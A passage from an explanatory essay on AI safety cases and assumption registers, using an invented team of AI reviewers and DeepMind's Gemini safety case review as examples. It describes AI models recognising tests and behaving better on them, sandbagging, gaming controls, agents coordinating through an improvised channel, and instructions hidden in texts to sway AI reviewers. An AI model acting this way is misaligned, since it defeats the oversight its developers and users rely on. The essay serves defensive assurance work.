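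*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* illustrates the same gap with a charity's AI agent that handles donor records. If the agent leaks nothing in 10,000 tests, the charity can say that it saw no leak and that the agent passed. The claim that the agent will not leak in service is a generalisation, and the claim that it cannot leak is stronger still. Dividing three by the number of tests gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on the leak rate, but only for requests like those in the tests.

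In a real case of this problem, DeepMind's reviewers judged that the company's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but they judged the support weak for the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use.

A specialist could check A6 by comparing a random sample of drafts with their sources before the reviewers see them. This would be better than comparing the planted faults with those that people have found in live texts, because that comparison leaves out any fault that everybody missed. Those faults matter most. If one draft in ten is faulty, 2,000 drafts contain about 200 live faults, and each reviewer should miss no more than about ten. This evidence doesn't depend on A6, although it is only valid if the specialist finds nearly every fault. It should expire whenever the team changes the drafting system or starts covering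 a new subject, because either could introduce new kinds of fault.

### Finding unstated assumptions

The team could have found A6 by supposing that each inference step had failed and asking how. For example, a reviewer that missed 5% of faulty texts in the test, and hasn't changed since, could miss more in service only if the texts were different.

An assumption register works only if somebody has written down the steps of the argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise Arthur Goemans and colleagues' safety case template on hacking capabilities for leaving out a step. The template claims that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, and it supports this claim with evidence but no argument connecting the two. A reader would expect that argument to contain assumptions about whether the tests resemble real attacks.

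A list of common doubts can help people who run out of ideas. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts published defeaters into seven categories and phrases its examples as conditions beginning with "unless". The right-hand column below applies the categories to the invented team.

| Category | "At most 7.5% of faulty texts get out, unless ..." |
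|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | the team has generalised from too small a test |
| Context | a rush of work makes the person skim |
| Validity of evidence | planted faults are easier to spot than live ones |
| Requirements | the definition of a faulty text leaves out some dangerous kinds |
| Structure | one failure at the supplier affects two reviewers |
| Adversaries | somebody hides instructions to the reviewers in a text |
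| Uncertainty | something happens that nobody has thought of |

The third row is A6. The last row is true of every argument but doesn't help the team decide where to look. Gohar and colleagues drew on only six safety arguments from ten papers, and they haven't tested whether the list helps users. They also warn that people who follow fixed categories may overlook new kinds of problem, so the team should write down its own doubts before reading the list.

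Outsiders can write defeaters too. Six people each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's safety case, roughly four person-months in all. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, as Leveson recommends. Each read the safety case alone before the group discussed it, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. They then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the developer's conclusion. These challenged DeepMind's reliance on evaluations, its reliance on human oversight, and the lack of evidence about how the company develops and manages its systems.

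DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a misaligned AI would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause it. The reviewers looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Both cases involved access to a trusted channel and a failure of ordinary controls, without any stealth.

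The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike cases were both accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the premise includes the word "cannot", so CrowdStrike alone is enough to disprove it. The reviewers also found that DeepMind had labelled its support for this premise "threat modelling and examples" when it consisted only of a short analogy with human employees.

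This trial shows that outsiders can find important gaps without much help from the developer. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model, so the trial doesn't show that finding gaps changes a decision.

Language models could make such reviews cheaper. Gohar and colleagues tried this on two assurance cases in *CoDefeater* (2024). *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) trains a classifier on experts' judgements to grade the defeaters that language models write. It cites a 2025 comparison that found language models' output "relatively good" but not good enough to certify mission-critical systems without people. Current models are much more capable than those in the early trials, so they may do better. The invented team should still use a model unrelated to its reviewers.

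The team can also use past incidents to find missing entries. For each incident, it asks which entry would have given a warning, and if none would, the register may be incomplete. OpenAI's improvised message board is a reason to check whether the three reviewers can see one another's verdicts, perhaps through a shared log. If they can, later reviewers might follow the first, and A3 would fail even if the models were unrelated. The CrowdStrike case shows a limitation of C1 and C2, which count faulty texts and so give a harmless misprint the same weight as a dangerous medical instruction.

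The team can also look for gaps in its knowledge. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three methods from systems safety to an AI coding agent inside a leading AI company. It takes each method as far as public information allows, then specifies what the company would have to disclose for the analysis to continue. The invented team could trace one text from draft to reader and mark every point where it doesn't know what happens. It could then ask the supplier about each point or record a new assumption in the register.

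### The list may be incomplete

The team can't know that it has found every assumption, however long it searches. But if two outsiders search separately, the team can estimate how many are still missing, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one outsider lists 12 unstated assumptions, the other lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second outsider found half of the first one's assumptions, so the second list probably contains about half of all there are, which suggests a total of 20. Together the outsiders found 16, so about 4 are still missing.

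This estimate assumes that the two outsiders' lists are independent. If both outsiders notice the obvious assumptions and overlook the subtle ones, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. The estimate is therefore better evidence that a search was inadequate than that it was complete.

An incomplete register is still useful when a listed assumption fails. But people may treat it as complete and take the absence of alarms as proof of safety. The team can reduce this risk by publishing C1 with its list of assumptions and the date of the last outside search. It should also keep some protection that doesn't depend on the calculation, such as a way to withdraw a text quickly after release.

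### Models that recognise tests

A more serious objection is that one hidden fact about a model could invalidate several entries at once. Suppose the reviewers can distinguish planted faults from live ones and are more careful with the planted ones. A2 and A3 would still pass their tests, the fixed weekly texts would raise no alarm, and the version labels would match. The planted faults may even be of the same kinds as the live ones, so comparing kinds wouldn't reveal that A6 is false.

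DeepMind's reviewers raised the opposite form of this problem, that a model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities (sandbagging). They found no proof that Gemini hadn't done so. They argued more generally that behavioural tests alone can't provide the assurance a high-stakes deployment needs, because the claim concerns abilities inside the model.

Methods from safety engineering may not be enough, because engineers mostly deal with complicated systems that fail by accident, whereas a misaligned model might look for the gaps in its developer's defences. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that one such method, FRAM, assumes a system's performance varies because people are doing their best under pressure. That assumption fails if an agent is gaming its controls.

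The team can make its tests harder to recognise by copying planted faults from real drafts and mixing them into the normal queue. It can also measure the reviewers' performance on live drafts, as with the specialist's sample. Neither precaution is certain to work against a very capable model. The stronger defence is to rely on parts that cannot behave strategically, such as a program that looks up every quotation or a gate that compares fingerprints.

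The register can show how much depends on the tests. If the team records "the reviewers behave the same when they recognise a test" as a separate assumption, it will appear in C1's support set and in the support set that C2 gets from the reviewers. C2 would still have the support set {A5, A6}, because the person's performance doesn't depend on whether the models can recognise a test. This is a good reason to keep the person, despite the cost.

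### Systems without a clear boundary

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that some basic concepts of safety engineering work for advanced AI at all. Engineers begin by drawing a system boundary, which separates the parts they are responsible for from the surroundings. If they draw it too narrowly, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if they draw it too widely, they become responsible for risks they can't control. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate and usually limit the safety argument to the system's intended use.

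Long argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI system raises the same unsolved scientific questions studied in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. OpenAI's incident suggests that these questions matter in practice. Autio asks whether "the agent" in that incident was the model's weights, one running copy, the copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group that communicated through the package manager. An engineer who treats one copy as the agent would look for faults in its behaviour and might never inspect the package manager.

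Feakins and colleagues accept that advanced AI is new but think the established methods can still help. They are probably right about the invented reviewers. Each reviewer takes in a text and returns a verdict, and the team can remove its tools, memory and internet access. The team can then treat the boundary as an assumption, "a reviewer affects nothing except through its verdicts", and monitor it using any unexpected network connection as the indicator.

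This reply is weaker for an agent that writes code throughout a company, because the company wants the agent to affect many other systems. The register could list the channels that people know about, but a capable agent might create a new one. Autio advises asking whether the boundary around the model is the one that matters for testing and intervention. The team may have to treat every system that such an agent can write to as part of the system under review.

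### Paperwork

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what an organisation has already decided. Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for advanced AI risk becoming such documents because developers tend to write them after development, and then argue that a system is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not simply because the planes don't crash during tests.

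The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effect on how people reason, and would rather see developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks, from the start of development until the system goes out of service. A register fits this approach if the team starts it before choosing reviewers. The team could then have avoided renting two reviewers from the same supplier, whereas a register written at launch could only have recorded the problem.

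Keeping a register up to date takes work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that continuously updated safety cases may produce more evidence than people can handle. Automatic revision also takes a lot of computation, and the field lacks common standards and tools. A register with six entries avoids most of these problems, but a large AI company's register might not. The company could limit its register to load-bearing assumptions and review the rest once a year.

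Without upkeep, the register soon stops matching the system. Help Net Security gives the example of a system prompt (the standing instructions to a model) that nobody revises after an upgrade. Productivity pressure, alert fatigue and growing trust all tend to reduce the safety margin.

A drill would show whether the register still works. With management's permission, someone changes a setting in one reviewer without telling the team and holds back the affected texts. The fingerprint on the next verdict should then fail to match, and C1 should be suspended within minutes. If C1 is still on the team's website a week later, the register is not affecting which claims the team makes.

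### Publication

A full register would also be useful to an attacker. The entry for A3 might reveal that one supplier hosts two of the reviewers, and the entry for A6 might list the kinds of fault that nobody has tested. Even the threshold for reading speed is sensitive, because someone who knows it can avoid setting off the alarm.

Several proposals deal with this by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The study that Help Net Security describes would put combined or redacted indicators in public safety reports and give the complete data to an appointed auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. DeepMind's reviewers would have a developer state that it is withholding evidence, explain the evidence's role in the argument, and let trusted outsiders see it where possible. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop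 with 22 experts, also supports tiered disclosure, together with independent evaluation and institutions that keep risk models up to date.

The hypothetical team could publish each assumption's general wording, its dependent claims, its expiry date and whether it has an open alarm. It would give only the auditor the planted texts, exact thresholds and suppliers' names. Readers could then see that C1 depends on independence and that the evidence expires on 31 May, without learning which company to attack. They would still have to trust the auditor's judgement of the evidence, so the auditor's own independence would need an entry in the register.
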